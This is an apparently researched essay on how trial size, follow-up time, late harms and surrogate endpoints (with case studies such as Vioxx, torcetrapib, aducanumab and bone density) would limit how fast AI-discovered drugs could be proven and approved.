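| Hazard ratio | Fall in the event rate | Events needed | Time to reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 3,786 | about 50 years |
| 0.75 | 25% | 508 | nearly 6 years |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87 | about 14 months |
| 0.2 | 80% | 16 | about 3 months |

With a hazard ratio of 0.75, researchers see about 87 events in the first year, 50 of them in the control group. With a ratio of 0.2, they see only about 60 a year, but they need so few events that the trial ends within a few months.

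This is good evidence for Amodei's argument, repeated in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that very effective drugs need smaller and quicker trials. Going from a 25% to an 80% reduction cuts the events needed 31-fold without any change in regulation. Researchers don't have to know beforehand that the drug is so strong, because they can plan for 508 events, check the data along the way and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming. Teslo accepts this in a footnote, but does not think it solves the general problem of long development.

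The three-month figure is a little optimistic. Schoenfeld's formula is unreliable for very small numbers of events, according to NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*. Laurence Freedman's alternative, included in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, gives 24 events for a ratio of 0.2, which would take about five months. Neither figure includes the time needed to recruit 10,000 volunteers.

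Researchers can also shorten the wait for a weaker drug by enrolling more people. Observing 508 events takes roughly 58,000 person-years, which 60,000 participants would supply in one year. A cheaper option is to enrol people at higher risk. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives a heart failure example in which a hazard ratio of about 0.85 requires 1,548 deaths or hospital admissions. About 54% of these patients would have such an event during the study, so fewer than 3,000 are enough, with a median follow-up of two and a half years. Among the 10,000 healthier people in the table, the same number of events would take 18 years.

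### Benefits that start late

Schoenfeld's formula assumes that the drug has its full effect from the first day. Suppose instead that a drug cuts events by 80%, but only after five years of treatment. The 10,000 participants would have about 500 events in those five years, split evenly between the groups, and these events would make the later benefit harder to detect. A standard analysis would need about two more years, so the trial would take seven years instead of three months. With 100,000 participants it would still take about five years and seven months, and adding more participants could not bring it below five years.

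Bowel cancer often involves a delay like this, because most cases start as polyps, small growths on the bowel wall. In 1987 Steven Stryker and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported on 226 patients who had kept polyps at least a centimetre wide, mostly from the years before doctors could remove them without surgery. The risk of cancer at the site of the polyp was 2.5% after 5 years, 8% after 10 and 24% after 20. In 2008 Siân Jones and colleagues at Johns Hopkins estimated from mutations that a large benign growth takes about 17 years to become an advanced cancer, which then takes less than two years to gain the ability to spread.

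Aspirin seems to interrupt this process, but its benefit took more than a decade to appear. The Women's Health Study gave almost 40,000 American women low-dose aspirin or a placebo for ten years, and the two groups then had similar rates of bowel cancer. Researchers kept following the women, and a gap opened after year ten. By year 18, the rate was 20% lower in the aspirin group (95% confidence interval 3% to 33%).

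The delay depends on the stage at which a drug acts. A drug that stops new polyps from forming would prevent relatively few cancers in the next decade, because most of those cancers will come from polyps that people already have. Cancer rates could fall much sooner with a drug that destroys existing polyps or very early tumours. Amodei says he is especially excited about selective drugs that do this, and his forecast of a 95% fall in new cancer cases within 5 to 10 years would need them.

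Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and the vaccine against it shows how long even an excellent preventive can take to reduce cancer. The best data on the disease's untreated course, which no ethics committee would allow anyone to collect today, come from a scandal at a hospital in New Zealand. A doctor there left some women with severe precancerous changes largely untreated in the 1960s and 1970s, and about 31% of them developed cancer within 30 years.

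The FDA approved the first HPV vaccine in 2006, after trials lasting about three years had shown that it prevented precancerous changes. Nationwide evidence on cancer itself came in 2020, when Jiayao Lei and colleagues published a study of 1.7 million Swedish girls and women. Those vaccinated before the age of 17 had 88% less cervical cancer. A year later, English researchers reported a fall of 87% among women whose year group had been offered the vaccine at 12 or 13.

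The fourteen-year gap arose mainly because the vaccine works best before a girl is exposed to the virus, and very few women get cervical cancer before their mid-twenties. The effect was large, so statistical power had little to do with the gap. Vaccinating older women would have given an earlier answer, but the effect would have been weaker. Swedish women vaccinated between 17 and 30 had only 53% less cancer. Most of the benefit is still to come, because the median age at diagnosis in the United States is about 50, and a girl vaccinated at 12 in 2006 will turn 50 in 2044.

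### Preventing Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease also begins long before symptoms appear. The protein amyloid starts to build up in the brain more than a decade earlier, according to *Donanemab in preclinical Alzheimer's disease* (Yaari, Holdridge and colleagues, 2025). *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* cites models in which the time from this symptom-free stage to dementia may be as long as 30 years. Nobody has scanned the same people for that long, but Victor Villemagne and colleagues (2013) repeatedly scanned 200 older Australians over an average of just under four years and joined the individual rates of build-up into one curve. They estimated that amyloid takes about 19 years to rise from the lowest abnormal level to the level typical of patients.

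The A4 trial was the first large test of treatment in this silent stage for people without a rare inherited form of the disease. Researchers gave solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid, or a placebo to 1,169 people who had raised amyloid but no impairment. According to *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer’s disease*, the trial ran at 67 sites from 2014 to 2022, with 240 weeks of treatment. Scores on tests of thinking fell slightly more on the drug than on the placebo, but the difference could easily be chance. Amyloid rose by 11.6 units on the standard scale in the treated group and by 19.3 in the placebo group, so solanezumab slowed the build-up without reversing it. The result was firm, but by the time it came out in 2023, solanezumab was no longer the best candidate, because other antibodies that clear amyloid had already slowed decline in people with symptoms.

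Another trial, DIAN-TU, made the wait more predictable by enrolling members of families with mutations that cause Alzheimer's, often in their forties or fifties. Carriers tend to fall ill at about the same age as their affected parent, so researchers can choose people who should soon develop symptoms. The trial began in 2012 with solanezumab and a second antibody, gantenerumab. In 2020 the researchers reported that neither had slowed cognitive decline. *Immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease* reports that solanezumab reached its target, but the patients who took it did slightly worse than the control group.

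Some participants then took gantenerumab for longer and at higher doses. In 2025 the team estimated a hazard ratio for decline of 0.53 among carriers who had started without symptoms and taken the drug longest, for about eight years on average. The 95% interval was 0.27 to 1.03, which just includes no effect, and the comparison was not randomised. If the benefit is real, the original trial missed it. Researchers can't resolve the uncertainty by enrolling thousands more people, because so few carry these mutations.

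Eli Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is testing one of the stronger antibodies, donanemab, before symptoms appear. Participants receive nine monthly infusions of the drug or a placebo, and raters assess them every six months. An event counts only if two assessments in a row show decline, so confirming it takes about six months. The trial began in August 2021, and *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, a copy of its registry entry, lists November 2027 as the expected date of the main result. Participants could be in the trial for up to 332 weeks, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

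Finding participants took a large part of that time. Yaari and colleagues report that Lilly screened 63,124 volunteers over two and a half years and randomised 2,196 of them. Most of the others failed a blood test for tau, another protein involved in the disease. The main analysis includes only the 1,202 participants known to have no sign of impairment at the start. After randomisation, participants waited an average of 68 days for their first infusion, because Lilly had to ship them tablet computers and complete the baseline tests.

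Better prediction of who has the disease could make the search for participants much shorter. But if participants joined at a steady rate, the average one entered about 15 months after the first, so recruiting everyone on the first day would have brought the result forward by only about that much. The rest of the trial is spent treating people and waiting for some of them to decline. Researchers could shorten that part by choosing people closer to symptoms, but they would then learn less about early treatment, which the trial is meant to study.

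Trial length matters for Amodei's prediction that Alzheimer's will be preventable. If AI found a much better preventive drug in 2028 and its main trial took as long as Lilly's, the result would come in 2034. A second attempt would not finish before 2036, the last year of his forecast. A drug that stopped decline almost completely in people about to develop symptoms could take much less time to test.

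Trials are shorter once people have symptoms, because researchers can measure decline in every patient instead of waiting for a few to cross a threshold. Donanemab's earlier trial in such patients took 76 weeks, though the result at that point may understate the benefit. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports that the benefit grew over three years, but researchers had to compare the later results with untreated people from a separate study. In November 2026, Volpe reported a similar pattern for diranersen, an experimental drug against tau, in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*. The highlighted dose reduced decline by 26% at week 76 and by 38% at week 96, compared with people who had started on a placebo. Treated patients still got worse, and the difference between the groups at week 96 was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale.

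### Conditions that give an answer in weeks

Many other diseases respond quickly enough that follow-up is a minor part of development.

| Condition | What researchers measure | Usual wait for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine attack | No pain | 2 hours |
| Bladder infection | No symptoms or bacteria | about 2 weeks |
| Depression | Score on a symptom scale | 4–8 weeks |
| Psoriasis | Clear or nearly clear skin | 12–16 weeks |
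| Hepatitis C | No virus 12 weeks after treatment ends | 20–24 weeks |
| Alzheimer's with early symptoms | Decline in thinking and daily life | about 18 months |
| Osteoporosis | Fractures | 3–5 years |
| Alzheimer's before symptoms | Confirmed start of decline | up to 6 years |

Hepatitis C is the most encouraging example for Amodei. The virus usually takes decades to destroy a liver, but a trial of a cure takes about six months because a blood test can show that the virus has gone. The drugs that reached the market around 2014 cured well over 90% of patients in their main trials. A trial for a slow disease can therefore be short when researchers can see directly that the treatment has removed the cause. Heart disease and Alzheimer's have no single cause that a blood test could show to be gone.

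A depression trial can also show relief after only six weeks, which favours Amodei's forecast for mental illness. But many patients who recover become depressed again within a year or two, so researchers who want to show a lasting recovery have to follow them for at least that long.

### How long a benefit lasts

The effect of a treatment in year ten cannot be observed before year ten. This wait cannot be shortened, because adding participants makes the results for the years so far more precise but gives no information about later years. Transformer makes the same point about cancer patients who stay in complete remission for at least five years.

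Five years of follow-up is too short for some cancers. About three-quarters of breast cancers are hormone-sensitive, meaning that oestrogen helps them grow, and women usually take hormone-blocking drugs for at least five years after surgery. In 2017 Hongchao Pan and colleagues analysed almost 63,000 women who had finished five years of these drugs with no sign of cancer. Recurrences continued at a steady rate for the next 15 years. Over that period, the cancer came back in a distant part of the body in 41% of women who had larger tumours and four to nine affected lymph nodes, and even in 13% of those whose original tumour was small and had not reached the nodes.

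These late recurrences also delay the evidence for better treatment. The ATLAS trial compared ten years of the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen with five. During the extra five years of treatment, deaths from breast cancer were almost the same in both groups, with a rate ratio of 0.97. Afterwards the ratio fell to 0.71. The trial started enrolling women in 1996 and reported this result in 2012. A trial of a new drug said to cure hormone-sensitive breast cancer could show fewer early recurrences within a few years, but it would take a decade or two to learn whether the drug had prevented the late ones.

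Single-dose gene therapies raise the same problem, because a patient may not be able to have a second dose. BioMarin's treatment for haemophilia A, a bleeding disorder, gives liver cells a working gene for a missing clotting protein. In 2020 the FDA declined to approve it until the company had followed all the patients in its phase 3 trial for two years. Average levels of the protein roughly halved between the first year and the second, though most patients still bled much less than before treatment. The FDA approved the treatment in 2023. The regulator's decision caused the delay, but the longer follow-up showed a biological decline that patients had good reason to want to know about before choosing a one-off treatment.

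### Late and rare harms

A trial that proves a benefit quickly may be too short to reveal the harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people. If the illness also occurs without the drug, one case doesn't show that the drug caused it, so researchers need enough cases to compare treated and untreated people.

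The event formula also applies to harms. Suppose the strong drug from the first example, with a hazard ratio of 0.2, also doubles the risk of an illness that normally affects one person in 1,000 each year. Researchers would need 87 cases to detect the doubling with 90% power. The 10,000 participants would have about 15 cases a year, so the trial would have to run for nearly six years. In the three months needed to prove the benefit, researchers would expect one or two cases in the control group and about three in the treated group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

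Under the international guideline for drugs that people take for years against non-life-threatening conditions, companies should treat about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. That rule alone makes it hard to fit the entire development of such a drug into Amodei's one-year path. Regulators could relax it for a drug with an enormous benefit, but even trials that meet the present rule would miss the doubled risk in the example.

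Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, caused harm of about this size. The FDA approved it in 1999. The following year, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on an older painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial, designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, settled the question. It compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people, and 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other serious clotting event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

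In the original report, the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. A later correction changed the statistical analysis behind that finding, so it is unclear how much of a biological delay there was. Part of the five-year wait came from a dispute over existing evidence, and an earlier placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk could have shortened the wait.

The harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) took a generation to appear. From the 1940s doctors gave this synthetic oestrogen to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston described eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with a kind of vaginal cancer almost unknown at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Eight cases were enough to reveal the link because the disease was otherwise so rare. About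 one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer, and no trial in the 1940s could have found it without following the children into their teens. But a controlled trial had shown in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriage. If doctors had acted on that result, daughters born over the next 18 years would have been spared exposure to the drug.

Gene therapies that insert DNA into a patient's chromosomes can also cause cancer years later, if the new DNA lands beside a gene that controls cell growth. In a French trial that began in 1999, gene therapy gave working immune systems to nine children born without them, but four developed leukaemia two and a half to six years after treatment. Developers have since designed safer delivery methods, but the risk remains. In 2024 researchers reported that 7 of 67 boys who had received Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease, had developed blood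 cancers 14 to 92 months after treatment.

The FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after gene editing or treatment with a virus that inserts genes into chromosomes. Companies can do most of this follow-up after approval, so it need not delay access. The Petrie-Flom Center argues that such monitoring must continue even if AI improves the evidence before approval. With early access, the first patients take a risk that nobody has yet measured. If a gene-editing treatment were approved in 2031, a 15-year follow-up of the first patients treated outside trials would end in 2046.

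## Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Researchers can avoid some of these waits by using surrogate endpoints. Between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main endpoint, depending on the field and the definition, according to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. The FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases in 1992. It requires only that a treatment's effect on the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and a confirmatory trial follows. Most cures for diseases that progress slowly would need a route like this to reach patients within Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

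### Why correlation is not enough

A drug's effect on a surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome. It is not enough for the surrogate to show which patients will do well. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with women who receive drugs for breast cancer before surgery. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women with no cancer left by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of women who still had cancer (hazard ratio 0.44). But when a new drug increased the number of women with no cancer left, that increase was almost useless for predicting whether the drug would reduce relapses and deaths.

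Arrows can show how this happens:

- **Drug → surrogate → outcome.** The whole benefit passes through the surrogate, so the surrogate is a good guide.
- **Drug → surrogate → outcome, and also drug → something else → outcome.** The drug bypasses the surrogate by a second route, for example by damaging the heart. The surrogate improves while the patient may get worse.
- **Milder disease → better surrogate, and milder disease → better outcome.** Patients with a good surrogate live longer because they were less ill to begin with. A drug that changes only the surrogate does nothing for them.

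Doctors can also weaken the link themselves. If they give stronger treatment to patients whose surrogate looks bad, those patients may catch up.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for surrogate endpoints, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out mathematically. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and a change that the drug causes in the surrogate must change the average risk. Among patients with the same surrogate readings, those who took the drug must also have the same risk as those who did not. This last condition rules out any effect of the drug on risk that bypasses the surrogate, but it is very hard to prove, because a trial that finds no remaining difference may have been too small to detect one.

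Statisticians now usually compare many finished trials instead. They plot the drug's effect on the surrogate in each trial against its effect on the outcome. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. It was 0.03 in the breast cancer example, but 0.85 for relapse-free survival after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type that responds to targeted antibodies. Using that surrogate could halve the wait, since it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die.

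A surrogate that has a high R² in early trials may have a lower one in later trials. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced bowel cancer, the time until tumours grew had an R² of 0.98 as a surrogate for survival in 10 older trials but only 0.46 in 22 later ones. They suggest that better treatments given after the tumour had grown may have weakened the link. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer surrogates in which 52% had a low trial-level correlation with survival and only 23% had a high one.

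### Drugs that improved the surrogate but not the patient

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs to suppress those beats. Nobody knew whether this saved lives, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged. The CAST researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. In the main comparison, 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate endpoint, but more than doubled the death rate. Deaths were common enough in this group for the trial to detect the harm with an average follow-up of less than a year.

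Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, was meant to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) gave the drug or a placebo to 15,067 people already taking a statin. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. But the hazard ratio for death compared with placebo was 1.58 (95% interval 1.14 to 2.19). NEJM Clinician reports that Pfizer had planned 4.5 years of follow-up but stopped after a median of 550 days.

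The drug also raised blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and disturbed the body's salt balance, which suggests that these side effects could have caused harm. Barter's team could not rule out that the intended mechanism was harmful too. A later drug of the same class, Merck's anacetrapib, helps distinguish between these explanations. It doubled HDL in a trial of about 30,000 people but reduced major coronary events by only 9%. Its effect on LDL would predict roughly that reduction, so raising HDL had apparently added little.

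Sometimes a trial exaggerates a drug's effect on the surrogate. In February 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer, although its advisers had voted 5–4 against. In one trial, adding the drug to chemotherapy had delayed tumour growth or death by a median of 5.5 months. Pazdur (2010), then head of the FDA's cancer drug office, wrote in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* that two further trials found gains of only 0.9 to 2.9 months. None of the four trials in breast cancer showed longer survival, and the drug's side effects killed about 1% of patients. Researchers had stopped the original trial after 65% of the planned events, and Pazdur thought its result might have been a "random high". The FDA revoked the approval in November 2011, according to PBS NewsHour's *FDA Officially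 Revokes Avastin Approval* (2011).

Makena, a hormone injection to prevent repeat premature births, stayed on the market much longer. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women in which 36% of the treated group gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The agency accepted fewer early births as a likely sign of healthier babies. The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries, according to CMA Joule. In that trial, 11.0% of treated women and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and the treated women's babies were no healthier.

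The manufacturer, Covis, argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk. Witten's *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (2023) records that FDA's advisers voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020 and withdrew it in April 2023 (*Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)*, 2023). Women had been taking it for twelve years, including two and a half years when the evidence was complete and only the legal procedure remained.

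A better surrogate would not have solved the whole problem with Makena and bevacizumab, because larger trials failed to reproduce the drugs' original effect on the surrogate that was used. Such failures may be fairly common. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites research showing that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate the benefit by more than 40% on average.

### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

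The FDA's approval of aducanumab, Biogen's antibody against amyloid, was probably its most disputed use of a surrogate. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. With more data, the high dose seemed to slow decline in one trial, EMERGE, but not in the other, ENGAGE. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven advisers voted that EMERGE was not sufficient evidence of benefit, and the eleventh was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, because it removed amyloid from the brain. Biogen had until 2030 to confirm a benefit in a new trial, but it abandoned the drug in 2024 without finishing that trial.

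By then, Eisai and Biogen's lecanemab and Lilly's donanemab had produced clearer results:

| Drug and trial | Patients in trial | Fall in amyloid | Decline compared with placebo, on an 18-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE (high dose) | 1,638 | 71% | 22% slower (0.39 points) |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE (high dose) | 1,647 | 59% | 2% faster (0.03 points) |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 71% | 27% slower (0.45 points) |
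| Donanemab | 1,736 | 84% | 29% slower (0.70 points) |

The newer trials make amyloid look like a better surrogate than it did in 2021, but it still predicts the size of the benefit poorly. In two trials of gantenerumab, the antibody from the DIAN-TU study, amyloid ended 56 and 66 units lower than on placebo, similar to the 59-unit difference for lecanemab. Yet gantenerumab slowed decline by only 6% to 8%, which could have been chance. Gantenerumab may have helped less because it left more amyloid behind. It brought just over a quarter of patients below the threshold for a positive scan, compared with about two-thirds for lecanemab.

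Donanemab almost completely succeeds in clearing amyloid, the surrogate endpoint, but patients still have about 70% of the decline seen without treatment. A scan that shows amyloid disappearing therefore gives little reason to expect a cure. It also doesn't show the main danger of these drugs, which is swelling and bleeding in the brain. About 24% of patients on donanemab had swelling, usually without symptoms, but three deaths in the trial were linked to such side effects.

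Accelerated approval saved little time for the drugs that worked. Lecanemab received it in January 2023 and full approval six months later, because its main trial had already finished. The FDA refused accelerated approval for donanemab, also in January 2023, because too few patients had taken it for a year. It granted donanemab full approval in July 2024.

### Surrogates that have worked

HIV researchers at first judged drugs by counting CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but the count was a poor guide to whether a drug prevented illness or death. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, about 1,750 people without symptoms took the drug zidovudine either at once or only after they became ill. Those who started early had more CD4 cells, but after three years they were no less likely to have developed AIDS or died. Tests for the amount of virus in the blood became available soon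 afterwards. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding a more powerful drug to two older ones suppressed the virus much further and cut the share who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%. The FDA came to accept 24 weeks of viral suppression as evidence for accelerated approval and 48 weeks for full approval.

For hepatitis C, the surrogate is clearance of the virus. Adriaan van der Meer and colleagues (2012) followed 530 patients with advanced liver scarring for a median of 8.4 years. Ten-year mortality was 9% among those who had cleared the virus and 26% among those who had not. This is only a correlation across patients, and those who cleared the virus may have been healthier to start with. A 2017 Cochrane review noted that no trial had shown the new antiviral drugs to save lives. Liver specialists replied that the trials were far too short to show it. They had a strong biological argument,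 since the virus causes the liver damage and almost never returns once cleared.

Among surrogate endpoints, LDL cholesterol has the best evidence from trials. The FDA approved lovastatin in 1987 for lowering cholesterol, seven years before the Scandinavian simvastatin trial showed that a statin could save lives. In a 2010 pooled analysis of 26 statin trials with 170,000 participants, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. Ezetimibe, which lowers LDL in a different way, later reduced events by about the amount that the statin trials predicted. Blood pressure has similar support from a pooled analysis of 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants.

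In each of these cases the surrogate measures something that causes the disease, and the drugs work mainly by changing it. Drugs that lower LDL by different mechanisms also gave similar results, so the benefit was unlikely to come from another property of statins. Extra heartbeats and low HDL were signs of a diseased heart or a high risk, but correcting them did not remove the danger. Even a good surrogate captures only one of the ways a drug can affect patients, which is how torcetrapib could lower LDL and still increase deaths.

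### How often accelerated approvals are confirmed

Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. A 2024 *JAMA* study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that only 43% of these uses had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, although the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and confirmatory trials for the other 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

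The 43% and 63% figures differ because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. Of the 48 conversions in the wider sample, which ran to 2023, 40% were based on longer survival and 44% on delayed tumour growth. Most of the rest were based on tumour shrinkage. In one case the FDA granted regular approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, with 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% of them to full approval, so patients had access to those drugs a median of 3.1 years early. Another 18% had been withdrawn, after patients had been taking the drugs for a median of 3.8 years. Only a third of the converted drugs had been shown to lengthen survival.

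Drugs that lengthened survival received regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the others. This supports Amodei's view that strong drugs need less time, but much also depended on scheduling. Confirmation took 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way when the drug received accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Since December 2022 the FDA has been able to require confirmatory trials to start early, which could save more time than most improvements in drug design.

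*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, who received cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimates that early access gave these patients a total of about 76,000 extra years of life, an average of roughly five months each, and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain in life, and 17% of patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn.

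The estimate depends on simplified survival curves and on guesses about which patients took a drug for which cancer. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more positive, reporting better outcomes with most of the drugs studied than with existing treatments. But the comparison used health records instead of randomised groups, and three of the four authors work for Genentech, which makes bevacizumab. The pattern in Naci's figures is still plausible. A few excellent drugs can justify early access for a whole class, so the case for early access would be stronger if AI made excellent drugs more common.

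### Bone density and osteoporosis

In osteoporosis, bone density is an obvious surrogate for fractures, since a scan measures it in minutes and doctors have used it since the 1980s. It lost credibility because of fluoride, which raised density in the spine by 35% in an American trial published in 1990, while spinal fractures did not fall significantly and other fractures rose. Fluoride changes the bone mineral, making bone denser but more brittle. Since the mid-1990s, companies have had to show that their drugs reduce fractures.

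*Proxy Praxis*, a series from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes the effort to restore bone density's standing as a surrogate for fractures. In 2013 a group of academics founded SABRE, a project to pool the results of past trials. Dozens of companies and research groups held the data, and some datasets had changed owners in mergers, so gathering and analysing them took until 2018. The group then spent seven more years in the FDA's qualification programme, which lets any company use a surrogate once the agency has accepted it. The whole project had a budget of about $2 million, less than half a percent of the cost of a typical fracture trial.

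SABRE eventually analysed 52 trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. For spinal fractures, and for non-spinal fractures as a group, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. The R² was lower for hip fractures, which are rarer. For these, the researchers instead calculated that a drug should significantly reduce fractures if it raises hip density by at least 3.18%.

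On 19 December 2025 the FDA qualified hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint for phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. It was the first surrogate to complete the agency's qualification programme for use in pivotal trials. Five months earlier, the agency had let one company, Entera Bio, use bone density in its phase 3 trial.

The decision saves more money than time. IFP expects trials of 500 to 1,000 patients that cost under $100 million and last less than 18 months. But FDA (2025) specifies the change in bone density after 24 months, and says traditional fracture trials take two to five years. Each trial would therefore finish zero to three years sooner, with perhaps a tenth as many patients. The lower cost could still revive the field. Teslo cites research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogates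 in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours.

Smaller trials also reveal fewer harms. Merck's bone drug odanacatib reduced fractures in a trial of more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke by about a third. By the event formula, researchers need 508 strokes to detect such an increase with 90% power. A two-year trial of 1,000 women would record about eight strokes. If odanacatib had been tested only in a bone-density trial, it might well have reached the market.

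### Whether AI could find and validate surrogates faster

AI can search for candidate surrogates by comparing thousands of blood proteins or finding patterns in scans that radiologists miss. Researchers can also measure a new marker in stored blood samples and images from old trials, so they do not always have to wait for new patients. But validating a surrogate still requires trials that measured the final outcome, and there are often few of them.

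A large search makes the shortage worse. Suppose an AI system tests 10,000 markers against the results of 12 finished trials, and none of the markers has any real connection with the outcome. About 15 of them would reach an R² of 0.65 by chance. Researchers can weed out the false ones with trials left out of the search, but many diseases have fewer than 12 finished trials. Genetic evidence can also expose a poor surrogate before anyone starts a trial. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied people with a gene variant that raises HDL and found that they had no fewer heart attacks. AI could look for such evidence much more widely.

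For bone density, very little of the twelve years was spent waiting for biological outcomes, because the fractures had already happened. AI could have helped to locate and clean the data, though one of SABRE's leaders told IFP that hiring more staff would also have sped this up. But companies had to agree to share their results, and the FDA had to make a decision. Teslo likewise expects institutions to remain the main limit. A public archive of trial data might help new surrogates as much as a better AI model would.

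Validation on past trials is least useful for the drugs Amodei hopes for. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate tested on older drugs may fail for one with a new mechanism, because the new drug may affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, such as through different side effects. If no drug has yet changed the course of a disease, the finished trials show almost no effect on outcomes, so researchers cannot learn from them which change in a marker predicts a benefit. The first effective drug then needs an outcome trial, unless a test can show that the cause of the disease is gone, as with hepatitis C. Biological-age clocks, which estimate how fast a person is aging from molecules in the blood or other tissue, have this problem because no drug has yet been shown to lengthen human life by slowing aging.

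## Testing treatments for aging in mice, dogs and people

The most direct way to find out whether a drug slows aging is to give it to some animals or people and not to others, and see which group lives longer. This takes three to four years in mice and decades in monkeys. Researchers have found several drugs that lengthen the lives of mice, but nobody has yet completed such a test in people.

### Mice

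The US National Institute on Aging (NIA) set up its Interventions Testing Program (ITP) in 2003, after years of contradictory results from small mouse studies. The Jackson Laboratory's *What makes us live longer… and how do we know?* (2026) describes how it works. Scientists propose compounds, and a committee chooses the best. The Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio then test them at the same time under identical rules. The mice descend from four inbred strains, crossed so that each animal inherits a different mix of genes. This makes a drug that only corrects a weakness of one strain less likely to look like a treatment for aging.

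One test takes 3 to 4 years from the birth of the mice and costs $100,000 to $300,000, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026). Miller is one of the programme's leaders. The ITP uses enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory loses its data. Using more mice would reveal smaller effects but would not give the answer sooner. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent group in which half of the untreated males were still alive at 794 days and a tenth at 1,069 days.

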